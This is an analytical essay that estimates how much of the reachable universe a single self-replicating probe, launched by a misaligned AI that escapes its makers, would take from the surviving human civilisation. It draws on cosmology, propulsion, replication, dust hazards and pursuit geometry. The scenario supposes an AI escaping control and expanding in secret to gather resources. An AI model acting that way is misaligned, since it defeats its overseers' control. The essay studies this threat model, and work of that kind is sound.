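# How much of the reachable universe a single rogue interstellar launch would forfeit

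## The claim, and the size of what is at stake

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star system, builds copies of itself from material it finds there and sends the copies on to further systems. The idea draws on the mathematician John von Neumann's work on self-replicating machines, so many writers call such craft von Neumann probes. Nobody has built one, but a single probe could in principle settle a galaxy and then move on to others without further help from its makers.

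Suppose that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, gets one such probe out of the solar system. People at home survive the AI and build a civilisation with good values, which can also expand into space. The probe and its descendants are the *rogue lineage*, and the survivors are the *home civilisation*. Both expand into the same territory, but the rogue lineage has a head start. How much of that territory does the home civilisation lose?

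### The strong claim and its two parts

On the strong view, a single rogue launch forfeits nearly all of the reachable universe, and the loss dates from the moment the probe gets away. The physicist S. Jay Olson, who models civilisations that spread between galaxies, writes in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) that staying at home requires every participant to agree, while cosmic expansion requires "only a single, isolated decision to launch one spacecraft", provided that the craft is fast and can copy itself. In *Capturing the cosmos*, an essay for general readers, he imagines a philosophy of leaving the cosmos alone that dominates for 1,000 years, then briefly falls out of favour. If someone releases one probe during that lapse, the outcome for the cosmos is the same as if the philosophy had never existed.

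This logic is older than the worry about AI. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler applied it decades ago to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of aliens. Centauri Dreams' *interstellar probes moving beyond bracewell* (2026) retells their argument that if even one civilisation had ever sent out such probes, the probes should have reached every star by now.

In both arguments, the probes have no competitors. Hart and Tipler's probes spread through an empty galaxy, and in Olson's thought experiment nobody else launches anything. The arguments therefore support the view that one launch is enough to fill the reachable universe with somebody's machines, but they don't establish how much that launch takes away from a second party that sets out later.

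The strong claim is that the launch cannot be undone and that the resulting loss is large. People tend to assert the two together, but either can be true without the other.

Olson's essay describes an irreversible launch that gains its sender almost nothing. One group launches probes at 50% of the speed of light, and a competitor later launches probes that are one percentage point faster. The competitor reaches the nearest large galaxy about 100,000 years ahead, and its lead grows with distance. A head start of ten or a thousand years makes no difference to the slower group, whose probes find galaxy after galaxy already full.

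Suppose a probe would take almost everything within reach if nothing stopped it. Until it arrives somewhere and builds its first copies, it is a single machine on a fixed course, and a home civilisation with a faster craft could destroy it on the way or be waiting at its destination. The launch is therefore reversible until then, even though the potential loss is enormous.

Someone can therefore accept that a rogue launch is final and still expect the home civilisation to keep 99% of the territory it would otherwise have settled. The dispute is over the *forfeited share*, which is the fraction of that territory the rogue lineage takes.

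### What the scenario assumes

The AI has to be able to build the probe. Olson regards spacecraft at 20% of the speed of light as already practical for humanity and self-replication as the harder problem, though insects show that small flying machines can find resources and reproduce. Olson also doubts that a superintelligent AI would launch without limit, because he thinks instructions that confine an AI to a small region of space and time should be much easier to get right than instructions to make everyone happy. This argument affects how likely a rogue launch is, but not how much of the reachable universe it would forfeit, and it is less reassuring about an AI that has already escaped its makers' instructions. Such an AI would also have a motive to launch because, as Olson points out, extra resources help with practically any final goal.

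There also has to be a home civilisation left to compete. If the AI kills everyone, or keeps control of the solar system for good, the future is already lost and the launch adds little to the damage. The question matters only if people recover and can launch probes of their own. Human factions could then also be rivals, and much of the same geometry would apply between them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races to grab offworld resources among the hard-to-reverse challenges that rapid AI progress could bring.

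The last assumption is the *first-arrival rule*, under which whoever reaches a star system first keeps it. Whether a latecomer could take a settled system is a separate question.

Some of the existing debate concerns that separate question. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, an online essay, lists self-replicating machines among the threats that could destroy a whole galactic civilisation, meaning probes that hunt down life wherever they find it. A reply objects that a civilisation could defend itself against them. That may be right, but it applies to systems that already have inhabitants. Most of the systems at stake in the race between a rogue lineage and a home civilisation have nobody there yet to defend them.

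### How much there is to lose

The natural yardstick is the *affectable universe*, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) as everything that a signal leaving Earth now at the speed of light could ever reach. It is a sphere centred on Earth with a radius today of about 16.5 billion light years.

Such a sphere has an edge because the space between distant galaxies is stretching and carrying them apart. Cosmologists account for this with *comoving distance*, which is ordinary distance divided by the factor by which space has grown relative to today. On a comoving map, distant galaxies stay nearly fixed, and anything travelling between them slows down as space expands. When space has grown to twice its present scale, a light ray needs two years to cross one comoving light year. On the standard cosmological model, expansion eventually becomes exponential,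 with lengths doubling every 12 billion years. From then on, light covers half as much of the map in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before. The total distance it can cover on the map is therefore finite, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never adds up to more than one.

Ord calculates that light released at the Big Bang could cross at most 62.9 billion comoving light years over all of time. It has covered 46.4 billion of them so far, a figure that is also the radius of the observable universe. The remainder is what a signal sent today has left to travel:

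62.9 − 46.4 = 16.5 billion light years

Less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can now observe lie inside that smaller sphere. It still holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Gravity binds the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way and its 54 companion galaxies, so expansion will never carry those away. Expansion will carry everything else in the sphere out of reach, and in roughly 150 billion years no traveller from the Local Group will be able to reach any galaxy outside it.

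The *cosmic endowment*, the matter and energy that a civilisation from Earth could in principle use, may be far smaller than the contents of the sphere. About 98% of the matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or plasma spread so thinly between galaxies that collecting it may be hopeless. The forfeited share depends little on how much is usable, because matter is spread fairly evenly on scales above about 300 million light years. A tenth of the volume therefore holds about a tenth of the stars and of whatever else turns out to be useful.

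Most of the reachable volume is also far away, because seven eighths of a sphere lies in the outer half of its radius. Olson concludes from this that seven out of eight of the galaxies that very fast probes eventually reach will never be able to get a message back to the Milky Way.

### Speed and delay

Probes travel slower than light, and this costs more than one might expect. A craft that keeps up a constant fraction of light speed has covered that same fraction of light's distance at every moment, so its final range shrinks in proportion. The reachable volume shrinks with the cube. At a tenth of the speed of light the radius is a tenth as large, and the civilisation can reach a thousandth of the matter. Applying the cube law to Ord's totals gives:

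| Top speed (share of light speed) | Range (billion light years) | Share of the affectable universe | Galaxies, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 16.3 | 97% | 19 billion |
| 80% | 13.2 | 51% | 10 billion |
| 50% | 8.3 | 12.5% | 2.5 billion |
| 20% | 3.3 | 0.8% | 160 million |
| 10% | 1.7 | 0.1% | 20 million |

A coasting probe loses momentum as the universe expands, so to hold a constant speed it must keep thrusting or break its journey into many hops and accelerate again at each one. Ord estimates that a craft allowed to slow down could lose up to half its range, which by the cube law is up to seven eighths of its volume. The law also becomes unreliable below about 2% of light speed, where the particular galaxies near the Milky Way matter more than the average.

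Setting out late forfeits much less. Each year, the radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light year, which permanently removes about one part in 5 billion of its volume, or three galaxies. A delay of a million years loses about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. These percentages hold for nearly any travel speed, since a slower civilisation starts with a smaller sphere and loses the same fraction of it.

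Ord concludes that there is little reason to rush. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success, or the quality of what the civilisation does in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion. An even smaller proportional gain in speed would justify the wait, because it would increase the reachable volume by three times that proportion.

These figures give the loss from delay when there is no competitor and galaxies become unreachable only because the universe is expanding. A rival would also take systems that would otherwise have stayed reachable for billions of years. Suppose the struggle with the AI sets the home civilisation back by 1,000 years. It would lose about one part in 5 million of its territory to the delay alone, so if the strong claim is right, practically all of the loss must come from the competitor.

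### If dark energy is not constant

These distances rest on the standard model's assumption that the density of dark energy never changes. Dark energy is the unknown component of the universe that makes its expansion accelerate. Cosmologists describe it with *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which equals −1 if the density is constant.

Ord considers other values of *w*. If it were between −1 and −1/3, the expansion would still accelerate and still leave only a finite number of galaxies reachable. If it were below −1, expansion would tear apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms in a finite time, an outcome called the Big Rip, and an expanding civilisation would have to hurry. If it were above −1/3, the acceleration would stop and a probe could go on passing new galaxies for ever.

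When Ord wrote, measurements put *w* within about 10% of −1. Since then the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies by the tens of millions from a telescope in Arizona, has raised the possibility that *w* changes over time. Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (2025) announced the finding that March. The strength of the hint depended on which catalogue of exploding stars the team combined with its own map and with the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. It ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 sigma. (At three sigma, chance alone would produce so large a deviation about once in 370 tries.)

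*Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest figure, 4.2 sigma, fell to about 3.2 when the catalogue behind it was recalibrated. The paper also merges two of the main catalogues into one of 2,884 supernovae and gets 3.1 or 3.3 sigma, depending on the statistic, while a Bayesian comparison of the models gives only a weak preference for change. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis of South Pole Telescope data, finds that two of the three supernova samples now yield less than 3 sigma.

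In the newest analysis, *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations*, Efstathiou (2026) is more sceptical, concluding that there is "no compelling case" yet for evolving dark energy. Using only the merged supernova catalogue and DESI's distances, Efstathiou found a preference for it of about 1.6 sigma. With the recalibrated catalogue the preference was 2.0 sigma, and it fell to 0.25 when Efstathiou dropped the nearest supernovae, whose brightness is hard to match to that of the distant ones. Camilleri and colleagues also included the microwave background, so their 3.3 sigma is not directly comparable with the 1.6. Efstathiou treats the microwave background separately because it implies a density of matter about 2 sigma higher than the other data do, and argues that small errors in analysing it could mimic evolving dark energy.

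Other cosmologists disagree. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, that she was "very convinced" by the DESI result. More data should help. DESI now has a five-year map, described by Lee (2026) in *The Largest 3D Map of the Universe Is Shaking Cosmology*, while Efstathiou's paper of 30 November used the second data release, which covers the first three years. One of Ord's more radical possibilities, that the acceleration itself is a measurement artefact, looks less likely than it did. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported in June that the case for acceleration had held up after recent doubts about the supernova evidence.

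If Heymans is right, the affectable universe could eventually have no edge. The best fit from Camilleri and colleagues has *w* at about −0.86 today and rising. Under their formula, *w* passes −1/3 before space has doubled in scale. After that, dark energy fades away and the edge disappears. But the formula is a convenient curve fitted to the past, and the data don't show that dark energy will follow it for another ten billion years. Schilling also mentions a Big Crunch, in which expansion reverses and everything collapses, as a remote possibility.

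For now, a cosmological constant remains the sensible working assumption and 16.5 billion light years the sensible radius, but a real change in dark energy could drastically change the total. Ratios are less sensitive to this uncertainty. Whatever the value of *w*, a probe at half the speed of light would at any given date have covered an eighth of the volume that light had. In a universe without a travel limit, though, waiting would put no galaxy permanently out of reach, and anyone's territory would end where they met somebody else.

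## What one probe must do before its escape is irreversible

To found a lineage, a rogue probe must on its own cross to another star, lose nearly all its speed, land on a body with usable material, build an industry there, collect energy and send working copies to further systems.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) quantify all of these steps to show that one solar system has enough resources to start colonising every reachable galaxy. They use exploratory engineering, designing with known physics and techniques that future engineers could plausibly master. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that occurs in nature and automate any task. An acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns, so they think a small machine could do something similar on an asteroid. However, they assume the sender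 is a united civilisation with most of the Sun's output at its disposal, and an AI escaping a struggle it is losing might have far less.

### Crossing and braking

Armstrong and Sandberg distinguish the replicator, the part that copies itself, from the probe, which is the replicator plus whatever it needs to stop. Their standard replicator weighs 30 grams. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, which they take from a detailed design Robert Freitas published in 1980.

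The launcher can stay at home, so the probe doesn't have to carry fuel for getting up to speed. A coilgun (a long line of electromagnets) or a powerful laser could do the work. But the probe has to bring its own brakes, and for a rocket the mass this takes grows exponentially:

launch mass ÷ replicator mass = exp(artanh(v) ÷ u)

Here v is the cruising speed and u the effective speed of the exhaust, both as fractions of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg put u at 0.567 for an antimatter rocket, 0.084 for fusion and 0.040 for fission. To stop a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light, a fission rocket must therefore weigh 31 tonnes at the start, about a million times as much as the payload. A fusion rocket stopping the same payload from 80% of light speed would weigh 13.6 tonnes. From 99%, the fusion rocket would weigh over a billion tonnes, while an antimatter rocket would weigh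 3.2 kg.

All of this is much easier at lower speeds. By the same formula, a fission probe that brakes from a tenth of light speed weighs only about 12 times as much as its payload, so even the 500-tonne replicator would need a probe of only some 6,000 tonnes. If the launcher wasted half its energy, sending that probe would take about nine years of humanity's present power consumption, which Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, puts at 20 terawatts. At half the speed of light, the same replicator would take more than 20 million years' worth. Light, slow probes take far less energy. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a 10 kg probe at 1% of light speed carries 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, about what a large power station generates in half a day. An AI that has to launch soon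 will therefore probably send a slow probe, unless its replicator weighs only grams.

A probe can brake without a rocket, but this limits how fast it can arrive. A light sail can slow down using the light of the star ahead. For a sail about as light as graphene, *Deceleration of high-velocity interstellar photon sails into bound orbits at α Centauri* (2017) gives a maximum arrival speed of 4.6% of light speed, for a journey of about 95 years. A faster craft could get there in 20 years, but without propellant it would fly through the system within hours. A follow-up, *Optimized trajectories to the nearest stars using lightweight high-velocity photon sails* (2017), shortened the 95 years to 75 by steering the sail in front of the star instead of behind it. It also found that a sail could enter orbit around Sirius after only 69 years, although Sirius is about twice as far away. An escaped probe's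 best first stop may therefore not be the nearest star, which makes its destination harder to predict.

A magnetic sail, a superconducting loop that drags against the thin gas between stars, works at higher speeds. In *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Sandberg cited an estimate that such a sail could stop a craft from 99% of light speed in about two centuries. The craft would travel a few hundred light years while slowing, so it couldn't stop at a neighbouring star this way. In *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong (2018) described another option, credited to Eric Drexler, in which the main craft fires the replicator backwards or slows it with a laser. The replicator doesn't have to carry fuel, which removes the exponential fuel penalty.

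### Building an industry at the first stop

Armstrong and Sandberg illustrate the next stage with our solar system. They would take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and generators that orbits the Sun and captures much of its light. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere with the radius of its orbit, would come to about 4 kg per square metre, which is more than thin mirrors need.

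The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of the energy goes into launching material off the planet, and most of the rest goes into processing it or is lost as waste. Each batch of material takes five years to become working collectors in orbit, which beam a third of the energy they catch back to Mercury. That energy speeds up the mining, which supplies material for more collectors. Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. Armstrong said in his talk that the main assumption is that this feedback loop can be closed. Growth is then exponential and the details hardly matter, but without the loop, taking a planet apart would not be possible in a reasonable time.

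The 31 years are counted from when the square kilometre of panels is in place, and a newly arrived replicator would first have to build those panels. At 4 kg per square metre they weigh about 4,000 tonnes, so a 30-gram machine would have to double its mass 27 times to match them. That would take a little over two years at one doubling a month, or 27 years at one a year. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) allows about 40 years for putting a system's resources to use, citing the 2013 paper. Freitas's much heavier machine needs 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathers fuel slowly. The *replication time* τ, the years between arriving at a system and launching the next probes, could plausibly be either about 40 years or 500.

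Once the swarm is finished, launching takes very little time. The next table gives Armstrong and Sandberg's results for sending probes to every galaxy in range, assuming half the launch energy is wasted. The last two columns show how long the swarm would have to devote all its power to launching.

| Brakes | Speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass (30 g replicator) | Galaxies in range | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30 g | Launch time, 500 t |
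|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six hours in the title refer to the fusion case. The probe without brakes relies on the expansion of the universe to slow it down, which works only for trips to the most distant galaxies. The galaxy counts are lower than those derived earlier from Ord's figures because these probes coast and lose speed on the way, and because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies. The 500-tonne results are also sensitive to rocket efficiency. Sandberg told MIRI that a fusion rocket 45% less efficient would increase the 11,400 years to a billion.

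However, a lineage could start spreading before it has built a swarm. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, the first square kilometre of panels would supply about 3 gigawatts. At that power, it would take 10,000 years to store enough energy to launch a 35-tonne probe at half the speed of light, but only eight hours to do so for one of Ivliev's 10 kg probes at 1% of light speed. The first slow copies could leave decades before the star's full output is available.

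Armstrong and Sandberg expect a replicator that reaches another galaxy to build its own swarm and send probes to nearly all the stars there at once. Two or three generations of replicators would then be enough to take almost every star, so one successful replicator could lead to billions of settled systems.

### Making copies without supplies from home

Nobody has yet built a machine that can make all of its own parts from raw rock. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed a small probe around current and near-term technology and estimated that it could reproduce 70% of its own mass. With no supply line, the probe would have to carry the other 30% of every descendant with it. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) notes that von Neumann's proof shows only that self-replicating machines are possible. A useful one would need considerable computing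 power and very sophisticated manufacturing, amounting to an entire industrial infrastructure.

Ivliev replies that interstellar expansion doesn't require perfect replication. Probes could repair themselves, scavenge, carry modular spares and make only some of their parts, and many of them could fail without stopping the programme. But in this scheme a living civilisation launches about one probe a year for 10,000 years, so it can replace the failures, while a single fugitive has nobody to send replacements. Ellery is more optimistic about the technology and expects humanity to have self-replicating machines in the near term, perhaps before it has engines that could take them to the stars.

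Even complete copies might get worse with each generation. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, compares probes with living cells, where the molecular machines that make proteins are themselves partly made of protein. If these machines are too inaccurate, each generation builds a worse one until the process collapses. Kowald models a probe's working condition after n generations as

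S(n) = qⁿ

with q = 0.95, a loss of 5% each time. Worse probes also take longer to copy themselves, and below 10% of the original condition copying stops. If the probes hop between stars 5 light years apart at 1% of light speed, they cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000. The lineage dies after about 45 generations and never gets beyond 225 light years.

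Kowald accepts that more accurate machinery would prevent the collapse, but argues that no builder would bother with it, because accuracy slows replication and mortal builders care little about results that arrive thousands of years after their deaths. An AI with very long-term goals would have good reason to make the machinery more accurate. Ellery proposes error-correcting codes, precise calibration and a cap on the number of generations. Calibration is the relevant remedy, because the codes don't address Kowald's problem, which arises in the machine tools even when the software stays perfect, and a rogue AI is unlikely to want the cap.

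Kowald's limit also depends heavily on the short hops. If a lineage fills a galaxy in three generations, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, a 5% loss per generation still leaves the third at 86% of the original condition. Wear over many generations is therefore a weak reason to expect a rogue lineage to fail, and the possibility that the first copy won't work is a much stronger one.

### One launch and one successful launch

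*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* quotes the novelist Charlie Stross on hostile self-replicating probes: "it only has to happen once". That is true of a successful launch, but a single attempt may well fail.

Dust is the easiest hazard to quantify. A craft with frontal area σ that travels a distance L sweeps out a volume σL. If each unit of volume contains ρ grains large enough to destroy the craft, it should expect σLρ fatal collisions, and its chance of meeting none is e^(−σLρ). For one of N identical craft to get through on average, the sender needs

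N > e^(σLρ)

As Sandberg notes, this condition tends to be all or nothing. One or two probes are enough while σLρ is small, but the required number soon exceeds any possible supply as σLρ grows. For their longest journeys at 99% of light speed, Armstrong and Sandberg get N of about 31 and send 40 probes "in order to guarantee that one arrives", but 40 give only about a 73% chance of an arrival at that range. A 95% chance would take about 92. If dangerous dust were ten times as common as they assume, they would need more than 10¹⁴ probes per galaxy. They list dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design.

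A rogue probe's first trip is far shorter, but it runs through the Milky Way, where Sandberg told MIRI that dust can be up to a few million times denser than between galaxies. He put the safe range there at about 1,000 parsecs (3,300 light years) for a very thin craft with a frontal area of one square centimetre, which would have a 99.7% chance of surviving a trip of 10 light years. Without better shielding, one with a frontal area of one square metre would take an average of about 30 fatal hits over the same distance. Travelling more slowly helps here too, because a probe can survive grains more than a thousand times heavier at a tenth of light speed than at 99% of it.

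Each of the other steps adds to the risk. Suppose that crossing, braking, landing, building an industry and launching copies each succeed 80% of the time. The probe then completes all five 33% of the time. If each step succeeds only 50% of the time, that falls to 3%. Launching more probes improves the odds only against random failures, such as dust impacts. A brake that doesn't work, or a factory that can't make one essential component, would ruin every probe of the same design. An AI that escapes with untested hardware may therefore gain much less from sending 100 copies than it would if their failures were independent.

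Early bad luck can still kill a lineage that has got past its first stop. Ellery notes that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail, but this describes large populations, and the lineage starts with one member. If each probe has a chance p of founding a working colony, and each colony sends out k more probes, the chance x that one launch leads to a lineage that never dies out satisfies

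x = p(1 − (1 − x)ᵏ)

With p at 50% and three probes per colony, x is 38%. With ten per colony, it is just under 50%, almost the same as the chance that the first probe succeeds. Nearly all of the risk that the lineage dies out therefore comes before a colony can send out copies by the dozen.

### The pursuit window

A home civilisation doesn't have to rely on the probe's bad luck. It can send something faster. Let the probe travel at speed v₁ to a *first stop* at distance d, and let a pursuer leave H years later at speed v₂. With distances in light years and speeds as fractions of light speed, the probe arrives after d/v₁ years and the pursuer after H + d/v₂. The pursuer gets there first only if

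H < d(1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

The right-hand side is the pursuit window. It has to cover noticing the escape, deciding what to do and building the pursuer. (The same inequality governs races across galactic distances, where the windows become enormous.)

A probe travelling 10 light years at a tenth of light speed takes 100 years. A pursuer twice as fast takes 50, so the home civilisation has 50 years to launch it. If the probe instead covers the 4.2 light years to the nearest star at half the speed of light, it takes 8.4 years, while a pursuer at 90% of light speed takes 4.7. The home civilisation then has about 3.7 years to launch, far less than the 31 it would take to dismantle Mercury. A civilisation recovering from a war with an AI would need to have its pursuer nearly ready before the probe left.

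An interceptor meant to destroy the probe in flight doesn't need brakes. Accelerating a 1 kg interceptor to 99% of light speed takes about 1/900 of the energy needed to get a 35-tonne fission probe to 50%. The interceptor would catch up with the probe H ÷ (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) light years from home. In the first example, an interceptor travelling at 0.2c that left ten years late would catch up after 2 light years. But it would then have to hit something that may be very small, cold and silent. If the probe changes its sideways speed by just one metre per second, it will be some 300,000 km off its predicted course ten years later.

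Arriving first is also more than the home civilisation strictly needs. The lineage is still in one place until it launches its own probes, so a pursuer that arrives before then may be in time. This adds the replication time to the window:

H < d(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) + τ

| First stop and speeds | Years to arrive first | Before onward launch, τ = 40 | Before onward launch, τ = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light years, 0.5c against 0.9c | 3.7 | 44 | 504 |
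| 4.2 light years, 0.5c against 0.5c | 0 | 40 | 500 |
| 10 light years, 0.1c against 0.2c | 50 | 90 | 550 |
| 10 light years, 0.01c against 0.1c | 900 | 940 | 1,400 |

For a fast probe, nearly all of the window now comes from τ, and the pursuer doesn't have to be faster than the probe. But the pursuer may find a working industry instead of a single machine. Sandberg told MIRI that nobody had worked out whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in such a fight. In *Space races* he treats claimed systems as safe from attack, because an owner can destroy its resources rather than surrender them, which makes an invasion unprofitable. That threat would be a weak deterrent here, because the home civilisation could accept losing one star system if that ended the lineage.

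### When nobody knows where it went

This assumes that the home civilisation knows where the probe is going. If it doesn't, it has to cover every plausible first stop. Ivliev counts roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light years, which suggests about ten within 10 light years. If the first stop is farther away, the time pursuers have grows in proportion to the distance, but the number of systems they must check grows with the cube of the distance.

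A Dyson swarm could send two of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes to each of 10,000 systems using less than a second of its output. If the rogue probe travels at half the speed of light and the pursuers at 80%, the pursuers could leave up to 75 years later and still be first to a stop 100 light years away. The home civilisation could therefore spend 31 years dismantling Mercury to build the swarm before launching them. For stops closer than about 42 light years, the pursuers would arrive second, and the home civilisation would have to depend on τ.

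It might also see the probe braking. Ellery reports estimates by Robert Zubrin that the radio emission from a magnetic sail is detectable at about 1,000 light years, but X-rays from a fusion engine at only about one. A probe of a few kilograms would presumably be fainter than the starships such estimates are usually made for. The news takes d years to reach home, and the pursuer then takes d/v₂ to reach the probe's first stop. At 90% of light speed and with a τ of 40 years, the pursuer arrives in time if that stop is within about 19 light years.

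Sandberg observes that the weaker side in a race has an incentive to launch early and in secret. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) expect that groups that fear pursuit will either flee at a large fraction of light speed or expand in all directions and claim as much as they can. Armstrong and Sandberg had already suggested that a dominant civilisation might also expand, filling most of the universe with "police probes" to stop anyone from escaping. They doubted that the escapers would take a large fraction of the universe.

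Such a campaign would take few extra resources, because the home civilisation in this scenario wants to settle those systems anyway. The probes it sends to look for the escaped probe can also begin settling them.

### The point of no return

A probe's escape is usually still reversible when it departs, since the probe may fail and the home civilisation may still be able to stop it. The probe and its copies are all in one place until the first copies launch for other stars. If ten copies leave and each independently has an even chance of success, the chance that they all fail is about one in a thousand. The home civilisation loses its chance to prevent this years before the copies launch, because a pursuer would need that long to arrive.

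The last date on which a pursuer could leave home and still arrive before the first onward launch comes

d/v₁ + τ − d/v₂

years after the probe's departure. This is the closing of the longer pursuit window, and it is the best candidate for the point of no return. After it, only the probe's own failure can prevent a lineage. Take the probe that goes to the nearest star at half the speed of light and needs 40 years to replicate. It arrives in year 8.4 and launches its copies in year 48.4. A pursuer at 90% of light speed has to leave by year 43.7, and nothing observable need happen at home on that date to show that the chance has gone.

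The strong claim, which dates the loss from the moment the probe escapes, is therefore close to right when the probe is fast and the home civilisation is badly damaged. If recovery takes 1,000 years, no pursuer can reach that probe's first stop before its copies leave, even if replication takes 500 years, so the escape is irreversible from the day it happens. But if the probe travels at 1% of light speed to a star 10 light years away and then needs 500 years to copy itself, the same damaged civilisation could recover for 1,000 years, launch a pursuer at 10% of light speed and arrive 400 years before the first copies leave.

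## Equal speeds: how a head start divides space

Once the first copies have left for other stars, the rogue lineage and the home civilisation are racing for systems that nobody has reached. In the simplest case, both travel equally fast.

Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, gives a reason to expect this. The difficulty of going faster must rise steeply within a narrow range, between the 20% of light speed that already looks practical and some unknown speed, below that of light, that nobody can reach. Civilisations with mature technology and plenty of energy should therefore soon reach roughly the same practical limit, and any that want as many resources as possible will travel close to it. Olson (2017), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, is more cautious, calling such uniformity "only one possibility".

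The argument applies better to the lineage's later generations than to its first probe, which an AI may have built in a hurry. Those generations will have the energy output of whole stars and as much time as anyone else to improve the design.

Equal speeds also make the mathematics easier. In the model of Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, expanding civilisations appear at random places and times. Each fills a growing sphere, and nobody retakes space that somebody else has filled. Let f(t′) be the rate at which new expanders appear per unit of volume, and V(t′, t) the volume at time t of a sphere that began growing at t′. The fraction of the universe that is still untouched is then

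g(t) = exp(−∫ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′)

This formula fails when spheres expand at different speeds, because fast ones can break out of slow ones. *Homogeneous cosmology* gives a more complicated version for that case, but most later work assumes a single speed, including *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) and Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026).

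Kipping also points out that if every new colony sends out craft at the same speed and without delay, the later fronts can never outrun the original one. The rogue lineage therefore fills a single sphere centred on its first stop, however many generations it goes through.

### The split

Suppose the rogue probe travels at speed v to a first stop at distance d, takes τ years to replicate there, and then spreads from there in all directions at the same speed. The home civilisation launches in all directions, also at speed v, H years after the probe left. Later stops delay neither side, and the first-arrival rule applies. Distances are in light years and speeds are fractions of the speed of light.

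Now take a target at a distance R, much farther away than the first stop. Let θ be the angle, seen from home, between the target and the first stop. The home civilisation's craft reach the target after H + R/v years. The rogue craft have to go by way of the first stop, which is closer to the target than home is by about d cos θ. (If the target lies on the opposite side of the sky, cos θ is negative and the first stop is farther away.) They arrive after

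d/v + τ + (R − d cos θ)/v

years. R/v appears in both arrival times and cancels, so the winner depends only on direction. The rogue lineage gets there first wherever

cos θ > 1 − v(H − τ)/d

These directions form a cone around the first stop. The part of a sphere's surface where cos θ is greater than some value c makes up (1 − c)/2 of the whole, which gives

forfeited share = v(H − τ) ÷ (2d)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Since the winner in any direction is the same at every distance, this is also the share of the volume.

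This result agrees with Olson (2016). *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* derives the exact boundary between two expanders with equal speeds. The boundary is a hyperboloid, the surface on which the distances to the two starting points differ by a fixed amount, and from far away it looks like a cone. Olson had in mind civilisations hundreds of millions of light years apart, but for a first stop 10 light years away and a range of 8 billion light years, his volume formula matches the share above to within about two parts in a billion.

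Suppose the first stop is 10 light years away, the probe travels at half the speed of light, and copying itself takes five years. The probe arrives in year 20 and its copies leave in year 25.

| Home launches in year | Where the lineage is by then | Forfeited share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The probe has covered a quarter of the way | 0% |
| 15 | The probe has covered three quarters of the way | 25% |
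| 25 | The first copies are leaving | 50% |
| 45 | The copies are reaching the solar system | 100% |

A launch in year 5 reaches the first stop in year 25, just as the copies are about to leave. This is the end of the pursuit window for equal speeds. If the home civilisation launches any later, it can no longer stop the lineage from forming, and the lineage starts to gain territory.

Both sides start in year 25 from points 10 light years apart, and each gets the half of space nearer to it.

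The last direction the home civilisation loses is the one pointing directly away from the first stop, because rogue craft can only go that way by flying back past the Sun. They reach the Sun in year 45, after 20 years out, five years of copying and 20 years back. If the home civilisation hasn't launched by then, it is inside the rogue sphere and behind in every direction. In general, the loss is total once H reaches τ + 2d/v.

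Five years is a very short replication time, given that 40 to 500 years looked plausible. If τ is 40 years, a launch in year 45 forfeits 12.5% instead of everything. The next table applies the formula to other cases.

| First stop, speed and replication time | Losses begin (year) | Share lost per further year | Everything lost (year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light years, 0.5c, τ = 40 | 40 | 6% | 57 |
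| 10 light years, 0.5c, τ = 40 | 40 | 2.5% | 80 |
| 10 light years, 0.1c, τ = 40 | 40 | 0.5% | 240 |
| 10 light years, 0.5c, τ = 500 | 500 | 2.5% | 540 |
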